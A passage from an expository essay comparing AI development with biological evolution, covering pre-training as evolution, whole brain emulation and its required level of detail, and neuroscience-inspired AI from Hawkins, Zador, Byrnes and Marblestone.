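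These figures are only illustrative. They assume that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, and nobody knows how to compare the two. Some other animals also learn from their elders, so culture didn't begin as abruptly as Pope's account suggests. But he is right that AI developers are less wasteful than evolution. They put most of their computing power into a single large run, instead of training millions of networks from scratch, making one small change to the recipe and deleting everything the networks learned.

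Pope uses GPT-4 as his example. Extensive tuning wasn't feasible at full size, so OpenAI predicted some aspects of the model's performance from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning combined took as much computation as the final run. So there is no billionfold reserve of wasted learning that some new development could release. Pope does think AI could improve very fast by other means, for instance if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data.

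Developers now train language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A reader commenting under Pope's post suggested that each chain might be compared to a short life that ends with a score. Another commenter replied that training can draw on the reasoning itself as well as the result. The model also keeps its parameters from one problem to the next, whereas each new animal has to start again.

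Pope argues that we understand what caused the human leap and that the cause is absent from AI. That is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat this one episode in human history, but he goes too far in concluding that forecasters have no reason to refer to evolution at all. Chalmers's claim that evolution needed no extraordinary luck could be true however much learning was lost along the way.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, does find a counterpart to evolution in pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of internet text. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) wrote, "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." He gives the example of a baby zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It couldn't have learned this from scratch that quickly, so evolution must already have set up much of its brain.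 A neural network with billions of parameters also needs a good starting point. Engineers can't rerun evolution to get one, but they can train the network on internet text. Reinforcement learning comes later, and Karpathy thinks it is more like the way animals learn.

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point in a large space of possible intelligences, produced by a fundamentally different kind of optimization from the one behind language models. He doesn't expect the two processes to produce the same kind of mind. He calls language models ghosts, imperfect imitations of humanity distilled from its documents.

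The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pre-training supplies the knowledge itself. The size of the genome supports his objection. Human DNA has about three billion letters of four kinds, so at two bits per letter the whole genome would fit in about 750 megabytes. Byrnes compares this with more than 100 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. He later conceded that the number of synapses doesn't directly measure stored information, since a perfectly regular grid of them would store none. But he thinks that even on very cautious assumptions, people must learn almost all their knowledge after conception.

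Karpathy agreed that the genome can't specify every connection in the brain and must include some learning algorithms. He replied that pre-training both fills the network with knowledge and builds general procedures for recognising and completing patterns, including the ability to learn from examples in the input. He would like to strip out much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the cognitive core. If researchers managed this, pre-training would look much more like evolution as Patel describes it.

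A lifetime's learning could also correspond to more than one process in a language model. The model changes its parameters during training, but it can also pick up a task from its current input without changing them. Patel compared the two using the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The finished parameters can hold only about 0.07 bits per token of training text. When the model reads new input, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened what the parameters retain to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what the model stores from its current input to working memory.

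The comparison is helpful, but the ratio exaggerates how much information the model gets from its input. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so most of the 320 kilobytes must come from the model's calculations about the token, which draw on what it learned in training.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects pre-training on human text as a starting point. When Patel asked him in *Richard Sutton* (2025) why a language model couldn't learn first from text and then from experience, Sutton answered that predicting what a person would say is different from predicting what will happen. He wants a system that learns throughout its existence, with no separate training phase, by acting, observing the consequences and adjusting its behaviour to gain more reward. Karpathy traces this idea to Turing's child machine.

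Sutton takes animals as his model. He thinks squirrels learn about the world without anyone showing them the correct action, and that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel countered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, arguing that hunting seals in the Arctic involves too many steps for anyone to reason out, so people have to begin by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed, but regarded imitation as a small addition to trial and error. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimated that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

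Karpathy's zebra example is a more serious problem for Sutton. If squirrels learn so well because evolution prepared their brains, then a machine that learns like a squirrel needs similar preparation. In practice, the researchers who design its learning method would have to provide it, as in Byrnes's analogy. Sutton does identify one large advantage for machines. Every child has to learn about the world afresh, but engineers could copy what one machine had learned into the next, which would avoid the waste that Pope describes.

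### Language models as a test of the precedent

Language models are the best evidence that engineers don't need to repeat evolution. Engineers built them without evolving them in a simulated world or copying a brain, and training them took a tiny fraction of the computation in the usual estimates for evolution. By 2025, as Patel pointed out to Sutton, one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Mathematical reasoning at that level therefore doesn't require a search on evolution's scale.

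But evolution did contribute to these models, through the people who wrote their training text. As Sutton put it, a language model imitates people, who have a model of the world. The text also contains the results of thousands of years of culture. So language models show that learning from existing minds takes fairly little compute, but not that a search starting from nothing could find a mind with little compute.

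Language models' dependence on human text doesn't matter to someone trying to build AI on Earth, where the text already exists. But a planet without people would have no such text, so one can't rely on language models to show that intelligence is easy to find and therefore that evolution didn't need much luck.

AlphaZero is a better example of learning from experience alone. It learned the board game Go without seeing any human games, and beat AlphaGo, an earlier program that had started from human games. Sutton sees this as a sign that systems that learn only from experience will eventually overtake those that begin with human knowledge. Karpathy thinks Go is too simple and closed for us to learn much about reality from it, and compares it to a harder version of tic-tac-toe. AlphaZero's designers could also give it the exact rules and let it play against itself as often as they liked, neither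 of which is possible for most of what people do.

### How much language a child and a model need

A child learns to talk from far less language than a language model is trained on. Suppose someone hears one word every second for 16 hours a day. This is a generous estimate, equal to more than six hours of continuous talk a day at an ordinary speaking rate. That person would hear about 21 million words in a year and 420 million by the age of 20. Patel's figure of 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 corresponds to roughly 11 trillion words, if a token averages three quarters of a word. That is more than 25,000 times as many words as the person would hear in 20 years.

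The ratio suggests that evolution gave children a great advantage, but it doesn't measure that advantage very well. Children also see, touch and move things, and can ask questions, so words are only part of what they learn from. A language model, meanwhile, learns far more facts than any child, in many languages, and its developers had no reason to use less text when more of it improved the model. A fairer test would train a model only on what one child experiences and test it only on what that child learns.

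Even if evolution's contribution had to fit into 750 megabytes of DNA, engineers might not find something equivalent easily. The size of the genome limits how much evolution could have passed on to each child, not how much searching it took to arrive at that genome. A short answer can still be hard to find. A thief guessing a ten-digit safe combination, for example, could need ten billion attempts.

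### ARC-AGI-3

A model trained on trillions of words might do well mainly because most problems resemble something in its training text. In 2025, Karpathy said that AI agents were not very good at tasks unlike anything on the internet. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to make learned text less useful. The test puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it must learn by trial what its actions do and what its goal is. People can solve all the environments.

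When the test came out in March 2026, the foundation reported that the most capable models of the time scored below 1%. That result is weak evidence of how later models would do, so what a high score would show also matters.

A high score by a language model would be hard to reconcile with the view that such models can only repeat what they have read. It would also bear on the case Byrnes doubted, that of a model with fixed parameters. Such a model can't retrain itself during the test, so whatever it discovers about an environment has to go into its context, the text it can draw on at any moment. A high score would therefore mean that the system can learn a good deal this way, although some of the credit might belong to software people had designed around the model.

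A game with a few rules to discover is still much simpler than a new job or an unsolved scientific problem. Developers can also train a model on similar games once they know what the test is like, and we couldn't tell from the score alone how much that had helped. A language model that did well would also have started with human text. To learn how hard evolution's search was, we would need a system that did equally well, in environments much richer than Go, without learning from anything a person wrote or did.

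## The case for copying a whole brain into a computer

Language models learn from what people have written, whereas whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain into a computer. A good enough copy would be about as intelligent as that person, no matter how much luck it took for human intelligence to evolve.

Researchers still use the framework that Sandberg and Bostrom developed in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI research was from success. They divided the work into three stages: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer.

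### From a brain to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on scanning methods that destroy the brain, because these are technically the simplest. Technicians would preserve the brain soon after death, then slice and image it as researchers do for a connectome. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that the images would have to show details 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick. Some parts of a neuron are only about 50 nanometres wide.

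A scan of dead tissue misses anything the brain held only as ongoing activity, such as a phone number the person was silently repeating. So the emulation would probably have no memory of the time just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't expect it to lose much else. People have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity, and were still themselves afterwards.

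Translation starts with tracing the neurons and synapses, as for a connectome. Software then has to identify each cell's type and estimate its parameters, such as how strongly each synapse acts on the next neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the parameters were the hardest and least understood part of this stage. For example, "silent" synapses look like working ones under an electron microscope, but they lack a certain kind of receptor and have little or no effect until later activity switches them on. A scan would therefore have to detect some molecules as well as shapes.

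Researchers could study living cells to learn which visible or chemical features go with which behaviour, then use those links to interpret dead tissue. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described inferring function from structure as unsolved.

To run the model, the computer repeatedly applies a rule to each neuron. In a simple version, a neuron has a charge that falls by a tenth at each step, and it fires when the charge reaches 1. Suppose the charge is 0.7 and a spike arrives through a synapse of strength 0.4. The new charge is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.03, so the neuron fires, its charge returns to zero, and the computer passes the spike to every neuron on the firing neuron's list of connections. A thousand steps might represent one second. Other rules change the strengths of the synapses as the model runs. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that without these rules, the mind would be severely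 confused and unable to form new long-term memories.

### Why emulation needs no theory of intelligence

The programmer who writes these rules needs to know how a neuron responds to its inputs, but not how billions of neurons together understand a sentence. Similarly, a programmer can make an old video game run on a modern computer by reproducing the original console's processor and memory, without knowing anything about the game. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a brain model would work the same way. For instance, if coordinated rhythms among neurons turn out to be essential for combining separate perceptions, an accurate model of the neurons will produce those rhythms, even if its makers don't know what they are for.

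The economist Robin Hanson makes the same argument in *The Age of Em*, a talk about his 2016 book of the same name. With a good enough scan and good enough models of every kind of brain cell, he says, engineers could build a model that responds to inputs as the original brain would. If they connected it to eyes, ears and a mouth, they could talk to it. Someone would have to convince it that it was the emulation, because its last memory would be of being human.

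In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, Hanson answered the objection that scientists can't yet explain the brain. He pointed out that engineers have already made working replacements for many of the systems that exchange signals with the brain, including eyes, ears and hands, while only partly understanding these systems. But a patient's brain can learn to interpret the imperfect signals from an artificial ear, whereas nothing would be left to make up for engineers' mistakes if they replaced the whole brain.

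Emulation needs some theory. Researchers have to understand the brain's parts well enough to model them, know which details are worth recording, and know enough about the whole brain to test the result. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged this, but claimed that emulation requires far less understanding than explaining intelligence would.

Chalmers put the argument in the same form as his argument from evolution:

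1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system of parts that interact according to laws, as every other organ seems to be. He makes the third premise true almost by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but points out that a system that behaved this way would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

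The second premise is the weakest. Chalmers argues that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, and so can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. Even if true, this shows only that emulation is possible in principle. It gives no reason to expect a large enough computer within centuries, so the premise depends on how much detail the model can leave out.

A successful emulation would also only match the person it came from. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it cleverer. He thinks further gains might come from faster hardware, large groups of emulations or changes to the copied brain. On the website for his book, Hanson emphasizes copying more, since an employer could train one emulation for a job and then make a million copies of it.

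### How much detail the copy needs

A model can leave out small-scale detail when the larger-scale behaviour doesn't depend on it, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers meet this condition, so someone emulating an old console can track the ones and zeros and ignore the electric currents that represent them. Turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies affect large ones, and nobody can predict the large ones exactly without tracking the small ones too.

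Nobody knows whether the brain has a cut-off, or where it lies. So Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels of detail, adapting a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala. Each level from 5 to 9 includes everything in the one before. The quantities are their rough estimates for a human brain.

| Level | What the model records | Approximate quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large processing modules, as in early AI programs | 100 to 1,000 modules, a guess |
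| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 10⁷ connections |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time | 10¹³ connections |
| 4 | Individual neurons, their spikes and the changing state of each synapse | 10¹⁵ connections |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10¹⁶ values |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10¹⁸ values |
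| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10¹⁹ values |
| 8 | How proteins have joined into larger complexes | 10²⁰ values |
| 9 | Where those complexes are inside the cell | 10²¹ values |
| 10 | The position of every molecule | 10²⁵ molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Up to about 10²⁶ atoms |

(Neurotransmitters are the chemicals that neurons release at synapses, and ion channels are pores that let charged atoms through a cell's outer membrane.)

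A more detailed emulation requires less understanding of the mind but more computing power. A modeller working at level 1 has little to store but needs to know how the mind processes information, which comes close to the theory of intelligence that emulation was supposed to avoid. A modeller at level 10 needs to understand mostly basic mechanics but has to record every molecule in the brain. Emulation looks most attractive somewhere in between, where scientists understand the parts and a computer can still store them all.

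In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Fiala thought a model would need at least level 4 to capture what is distinctive about one person's brain, and probably level 6 or deeper to capture everything its chemistry contributes to its computations. The opinions of a few people at a workshop on emulation are weak evidence. Even within the range most participants chose, a level 6 model would have to store more than a hundred times as much data as a level 4 model, if the roadmap is right in its estimate of eight bytes for each connection at level 4 and one byte for each value at level 6.

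For machine intelligence, the copy may not have to reproduce a specific person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that also keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. The first would be a success for AI even if it started with no knowledge, since people could then educate it. They would be teaching it as Turing proposed to teach his child machine, but without having to design its mind first.

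### What a minimal emulation must include

A list of requirements makes it harder to call every large network of artificial neurons a brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, give five for what they call a minimal brain emulation:

- It covers nearly all the brain's neurons.
- Its connections follow an accurate map of the synapses.
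- It distinguishes different types of cell.
- It represents each neuron by at least a single point that receives and sends signals.
- It runs on a time scale fine enough to follow spikes.

This is roughly level 4 of the roadmap. A model that meets all five requirements could still behave quite differently from the brain. Suppose a neuron receives signals from three others, A, B and C, and fires when its total input reaches 1. Each working synapse contributes 0.6, but the one from C is silent, so the real neuron fires only when A and B are both active. A modeller who can't see that C's synapse is silent will give it a strength of 0.6 too. The model neuron will then fire when any two of the three are active, even though the wiring, the cell types and the timing are all correct.

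The list also doesn't require learning, or any of the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, uses a stricter definition that adds both, along with neurons divided into several compartments and a virtual body. Schons says no existing model is fully accurate biologically. Even a model with all the features he requires could have the wrong parameters.

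Researchers can test whether an emulation is faithful by checking that it predicts recordings they didn't use to build it, and that it responds as the animal does when they switch particular neurons on or off. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers the training. This test is especially good because a generic model of the species should fail it.

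### Penrose's objection

The physicist Roger Penrose holds that no computer could emulate human thought. As Chalmers describes his view, the brain is a mechanical system but relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If Penrose is right, even a perfect scan of a brain and unlimited computing power would not be enough to emulate human thought.

Chalmers replies that AI doesn't have to run on an ordinary computer. If the brain uses special quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. AI would then still be possible, but not by copying a brain into an ordinary computer.

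Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that quantum effects matter in the brain beyond their role in ordinary chemistry, and nothing the brain does that seems to need them. They also cite the physicist Max Tegmark, who calculated that the quantum states in question would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds at most, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect the activity of neurons. Defenders of the quantum view answer that something in the cell might protect these states.

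Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was very unlikely to require quantum computation, and that a quantum computer might work if it did. But using a quantum computer wouldn't fully answer Penrose's objection. Given enough time, an ordinary computer can calculate anything a standard quantum computer can, so neither could carry out a process that no algorithm can reproduce.

A more common doubt is that brains are analog, with signals that vary continuously, while computers round everything to a limited number of digits. If a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and the computer stores it as a 16-bit number, there are 65,536 possible levels, about 1.5 microvolts apart. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, background noise in electrical recordings from the brain is typically tens of microvolts. The rounding error is therefore much smaller than disturbances the brain already copes with.

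### Brains without bodies

Some critics think a brain is only part of what makes a mind. *David Chalmers* (2010), a post on the blog Integral Options about Chalmers's paper, draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's account of feelings and emotions, which both depend on a body. The blogger concludes that a machine without a body could have no personal identity and no consciousness as we know it.

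Advocates of emulation can accept much of this, because they plan to give the emulation a robotic or virtual body. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation might run for a short time without a body, but noted that people deprived of sensation or movement begin to have trouble thinking and perceiving within a few days. A first emulation's virtual body doesn't have to be very realistic, and by 2008 an ordinary workstation could already run a model of the human body with 200 bones.

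The body's chemistry is harder to model, since hormones and nutrients affect mood, hunger and attention. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 compounds are relevant. Most of their levels change over seconds or longer, slower than spikes, so they expected modeling them to be complicated but much less demanding than modeling the brain itself. The spinal cord also learns some control of movement. An emulation given a generic cord might be unable to move its virtual body properly for months, like a patient recovering from a spinal injury.

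Paralysed patients keep their intelligence and personality, which suggests that a mind can survive losing much of its contact with its body. This evidence is limited, because a paralysed person still has a heartbeat, hormones and a face. But the objection that a mind needs a body mainly adds to what engineers must model. To rule out emulation, a critic would have to show that the body contributes something no simulated or artificial body could supply.

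### If the necessary detail lies too deep

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no scale separation above individual atoms, meaning no level below which the finer details can be ignored. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small events in the brain do sometimes have large effects.

They reply that an emulation only has to behave as the original might have, not make the same decision every time. The brain is noisy, and the same person might have decided differently if a few molecules had moved differently. Since brains function well despite this noise, they presumably don't depend on the exact position of every molecule.

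This is a good argument that a model doesn't need to copy random detail, but it doesn't show that the model can leave out a chemical process that pushes neurons in a consistent direction. Leaving one out would cause an error that wouldn't average out. In 2008, researchers already knew of more than 200 substances that adjust the activity of neurons, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely have to include undiscovered ones too. They expected these to be easy to add once scientists had identified them.

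Researchers can settle which biological details are necessary by modelling the same small piece of brain at several levels and comparing each model with the real tissue. If adding proteins makes no difference to the behaviour that matters, the modeller can leave them out. Zanichelli and colleagues still list this question as unresolved, so the poll's answer of levels 4 to 6 remains an educated guess.

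### What partial success would bring

People trying to copy a whole brain would first have to understand many of its small parts, and that understanding might be enough to build AI. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that if researchers could efficiently simulate the small circuits of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and the rules by which its synapses change, the result might serve as a general learning system. Its builders wouldn't need to scan an entire brain, copy anyone's memories, or simulate what neurons do merely to stay alive. Schons similarly suggests that researchers could mine brains for the algorithms that evolution has developed. On this view, brain-like AI would arrive before any emulation of a human brain.

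Building AI from parts of a copied brain would require a piece of cortex to do something useful by itself, and engineers to recognise what it was doing. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the inputs, outputs and function of some of the most heavily studied circuits were still poorly characterised. The main argument for emulation is that a complete copy might work without anyone understanding it. That argument doesn't extend to a partial copy, because a builder with only some of the parts has to know which ones matter and how to fit them into something else.

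The length of any head start would depend on which technology came last. If computing power came last, researchers would already have good scans and models of neurons, and they could spend years emulating larger and larger animal brains. AI developers would have plenty of time to borrow from this work. If good models of neurons came last, the scanners and computers would already be available, and researchers could move quickly from simple animals to humans. Brain-like AI might then come only slightly before human emulation, or not before it at all.

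Once brain-like AI existed, people who only wanted an intelligent machine would have much less reason to finish emulating a whole brain, though those who wanted to preserve a particular person's mind would still have one. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that human-level AI would remove part of the scientific and economic case for emulation.

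## Borrowing the brain's principles without copying it

Many researchers who look to the brain for help with AI want to find out which of its methods make it intelligent, then write programs that use those methods, without copying the brain itself. They don't need to scan a whole brain or decide whether a model must include every protein. But they do need to understand how the brain works, which emulation is supposed to make unnecessary.

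In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind make the case for this approach. They assume that general intelligence has a vast number of possible designs, very few of which work. The brain is the only design known to work, so studying it should narrow the search. This argument, like the one for copying a brain, is weaker if a great many designs would work, because engineers could then find one without studying the brain.

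The neuroscientist David Marr thought that understanding a complex biological system meant describing it at three levels. A pocket calculator, for example, has a task (adding numbers), a method (working column by column and carrying) and a physical mechanism (a chip). Hassabis and colleagues want to borrow the brain's tasks and methods, and think its physical mechanism matters much less. They also think neuroscience can help engineers judge existing methods. If a method performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to keep working on it.

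### Hawkins's search for one algorithm

People who want to borrow from the brain disagree about which of its methods matter. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the research company Numenta, thinks there is essentially one to find. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes the neocortex as a sheet of tissue that makes up about 75% of the brain and repeats the same circuit and algorithm throughout. If he is right, understanding one small patch would explain much of human intelligence.

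Hawkins calls his account of this algorithm the thousand brains theory. Each small column of cortex learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with where on the object it is sensing, and the columns then vote on what the object is. Suppose one finger feels a round rim, which could belong to a mug or a bowl, and another feels a handle, which could belong to a mug or a suitcase. Only a mug fits both sensations. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, is writing open-source software based on the theory.

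Hawkins also stresses that brains never stop learning. Microsoft's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* retells an example from his book *On Intelligence*, in which someone repairs a basement step that has always been a few inches off. A person soon gets used to the new step, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release. Jeff Bezos is backing a company that hopes to build AI that learns continuously and uses far less power than today's language models, according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which quotes a report in Wired.

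Researchers know from the repeated circuit where to look for the algorithm, but they haven't found it. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that no one knows what the cortex is trying to predict or how it learns to predict it.

### Zador's genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks animals owe their abilities less to how they learn than to what is innate. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he points out that spiders are born ready to hunt and colts can walk within hours of birth. Some artificial networks, by contrast, need over ten million labelled examples to learn to answer questions about pictures. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would take almost four months to ask that many.

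Zador's best evidence is from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Evolution would favour such instincts, he explains, because if one species is almost fully competent at birth and another needs a month to reach the same level, more of the first will survive to reproduce. Evolution favours learning when it eventually leads to better performance, or when the environment changes too quickly for instinct to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, for example, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

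Instincts must pass from parent to offspring through the genome, which is far too small to list the connections in a large brain. Zador assumes that a human brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Specifying where one synapse leads means identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is a little more than 10¹¹. Listing every connection would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome holds at most 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, so it is about 600,000 times too small. (Zador calls the shortfall at least six orders of magnitude, but his figures give slightly less.) The genome also has to encode the rest of the body, which leaves even less space for wiring.

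The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to list every connection among its 302 neurons. A grid with one bit for each possible connection takes about 90,000 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the genome's capacity at about 200 million bits, so the grid would fill less than 0.1% of it.

Zador concludes that for large brains the genome must contain rules for wiring instead of a list of connections, and he calls this restriction the genomic bottleneck. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. He suspects that the bottleneck helps, because it favours general rules that work in many parts of the brain over details that suit only one. He notes that one lungfish's genome is more than 40 times larger than ours, so evolution could have given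 us a larger one. This is weak evidence, because most of the extra DNA in very large genomes consists of repeated sequences, not additional instructions.

The calculation can't show how much of the brain's ability is innate. Byrnes used much the same comparison to argue that people must learn nearly all their knowledge, while Zador uses it to argue for instinct. Both views are possible because the genome is too small to list the synapses but easily large enough to encode instincts. The deer mice are much better evidence for Zador's view than the calculation.

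Zador draws two lessons for engineers. The first is that they should explore many more wiring patterns, since existing networks use only a tiny fraction of those possible. The second is that a trained network reused for a new task might generalise better if engineers carried over a compressed version of it. They usually carry over most or all of its connections, whereas evolution passes on only a compressed set of rules.

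### Compressing an artificial network

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this idea by using a small network as the genome of a larger one. They gave each neuron in the large network a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that help real neurons find their partners. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates how strongly they should be connected. Running it on every pair produces the large network.

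The researchers trained the large network on a task for several steps, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They used the small network's approximations as the large network's new starting point and repeated the process. The table shows how well the large network did with the connection strengths the small one generated, before any further training. Guessing at random would score 10% on either task.

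| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, the network started at nearly full skill even when compressed about 3,500-fold. So a short set of rules can produce a network that works from the start, and the method applies to more than one kind of task.

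The results for learning were less encouraging. On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but then learned no faster than ordinary ones, although Zador had suggested that innate structure lets animals learn very quickly. Results were mixed when the rules were transferred to new tasks. A network generated from rules for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from random connections. Rules learned from the photographs helped with reading house numbers as much as copying all the original connections did.

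Shuvaev and colleagues tested both ordinary and compressed networks on a simulated cheetah that earned rewards for moving forwards. The ordinary networks often made it move in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, while the compressed networks made it run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster. Compression seems to have ruled out tricks that worked only under the original conditions.

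These experiments differ greatly from evolution, though. The small network learned by gradient descent from connections that the large one had already learned, whereas animals can't write what they learn back into their genes. Even the largest compression was less than a hundredth of the one Zador calculated for the human brain. The experiments also don't show that AI needs a bottleneck, since ordinary networks without one reached 98% and 89% on the tasks in the table.

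### Byrnes and Marblestone on what the brain learns from

Marblestone thinks the brain's training signals are the most important thing to borrow. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and its training signal, which measures how well the system is doing. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. They tend to use mathematically simple signals, such as how well a model predicts the next word. He suspects that evolution built many specialised ones, which train different parts of the brain at different ages.

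He bases much of this on a theory by Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of fixed instincts. It produces reflexes and sends the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. According to this theory, humans learn to deceive each other and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems reward different things, although their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

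This arrangement would fit easily through Zador's bottleneck. Patel suggested that a reward might take a single line in a programming language. A thousand such lines of fifty characters each would take up about 50 kilobytes, or one fifteen-thousandth of the genome's capacity. Detecting faces or spiders would take far more code, but the genome has room for that too.

A harder problem is how fixed instincts could respond to things that didn't exist when those instincts evolved. People can feel ashamed of a mistake on a podcast, for example, though their genes contain no description of podcasts. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains "thought assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose a baby flinches whenever something small and dark scuttles towards it. An assessor learns which activity in the cortex tends to come just before a flinch, so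 the genes don't have to specify in advance which neurons will represent spiders. As the child's understanding grows, that activity comes to include the idea of a spider, and the words "there's a spider on your back" can then trigger a flinch.

Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found an unexpectedly large share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory, since a set of separate instincts would need many specialised circuits, while a general learning system could repeat a few. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hunger, so they might need many cell types even if they played no part in training the cortex. Fruit flies provide more direct evidence. They have about 20 kinds of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and each kind sends signals to a different part of the fly's learning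 centre. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated.

Zador and Byrnes can explain some of the same observations differently. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces still prefer faces when they first see them. Zador attributes this to innate circuits that provide a scaffold for learning individual faces. On Byrnes's theory, a simple face detector outside the cortex could direct the monkey's attention, and the cortex would learn the rest. An engineer following Zador would concentrate on the network's initial wiring, and one following Byrnes on its rewards. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to find out how much useful structure the cortex has before it receives any sensory input.

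In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes argues that learning enough about the brain to build a brain-like AGI is dramatically easier than understanding the whole brain. He compares it to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which a person can do without being able to explain what the trained network's millions of parameters do. The comparison is fair if the brain's learning rules are simple, but if they depend on hundreds of specialised signals, engineers will have to identify many of those too.

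### What AI has borrowed so far

Artificial neural networks came from neuroscience. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were trying to describe the nervous system in 1943 when they proposed treating each neuron as a switch that is either on or off. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both are on, and "or" if it fires when at least one is on. Networks of such units can perform simple logical calculations.

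The convolutional network, a design long used for recognising images, has the clearest biological ancestry. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recording from single neurons in the visual cortex. They distinguished simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, from complex cells, which respond to the edge anywhere in a slightly larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers modelled on the two kinds of cell, so that later layers could recognise more complicated shapes wherever they appeared. By 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues were training networks with a similar layout by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error.

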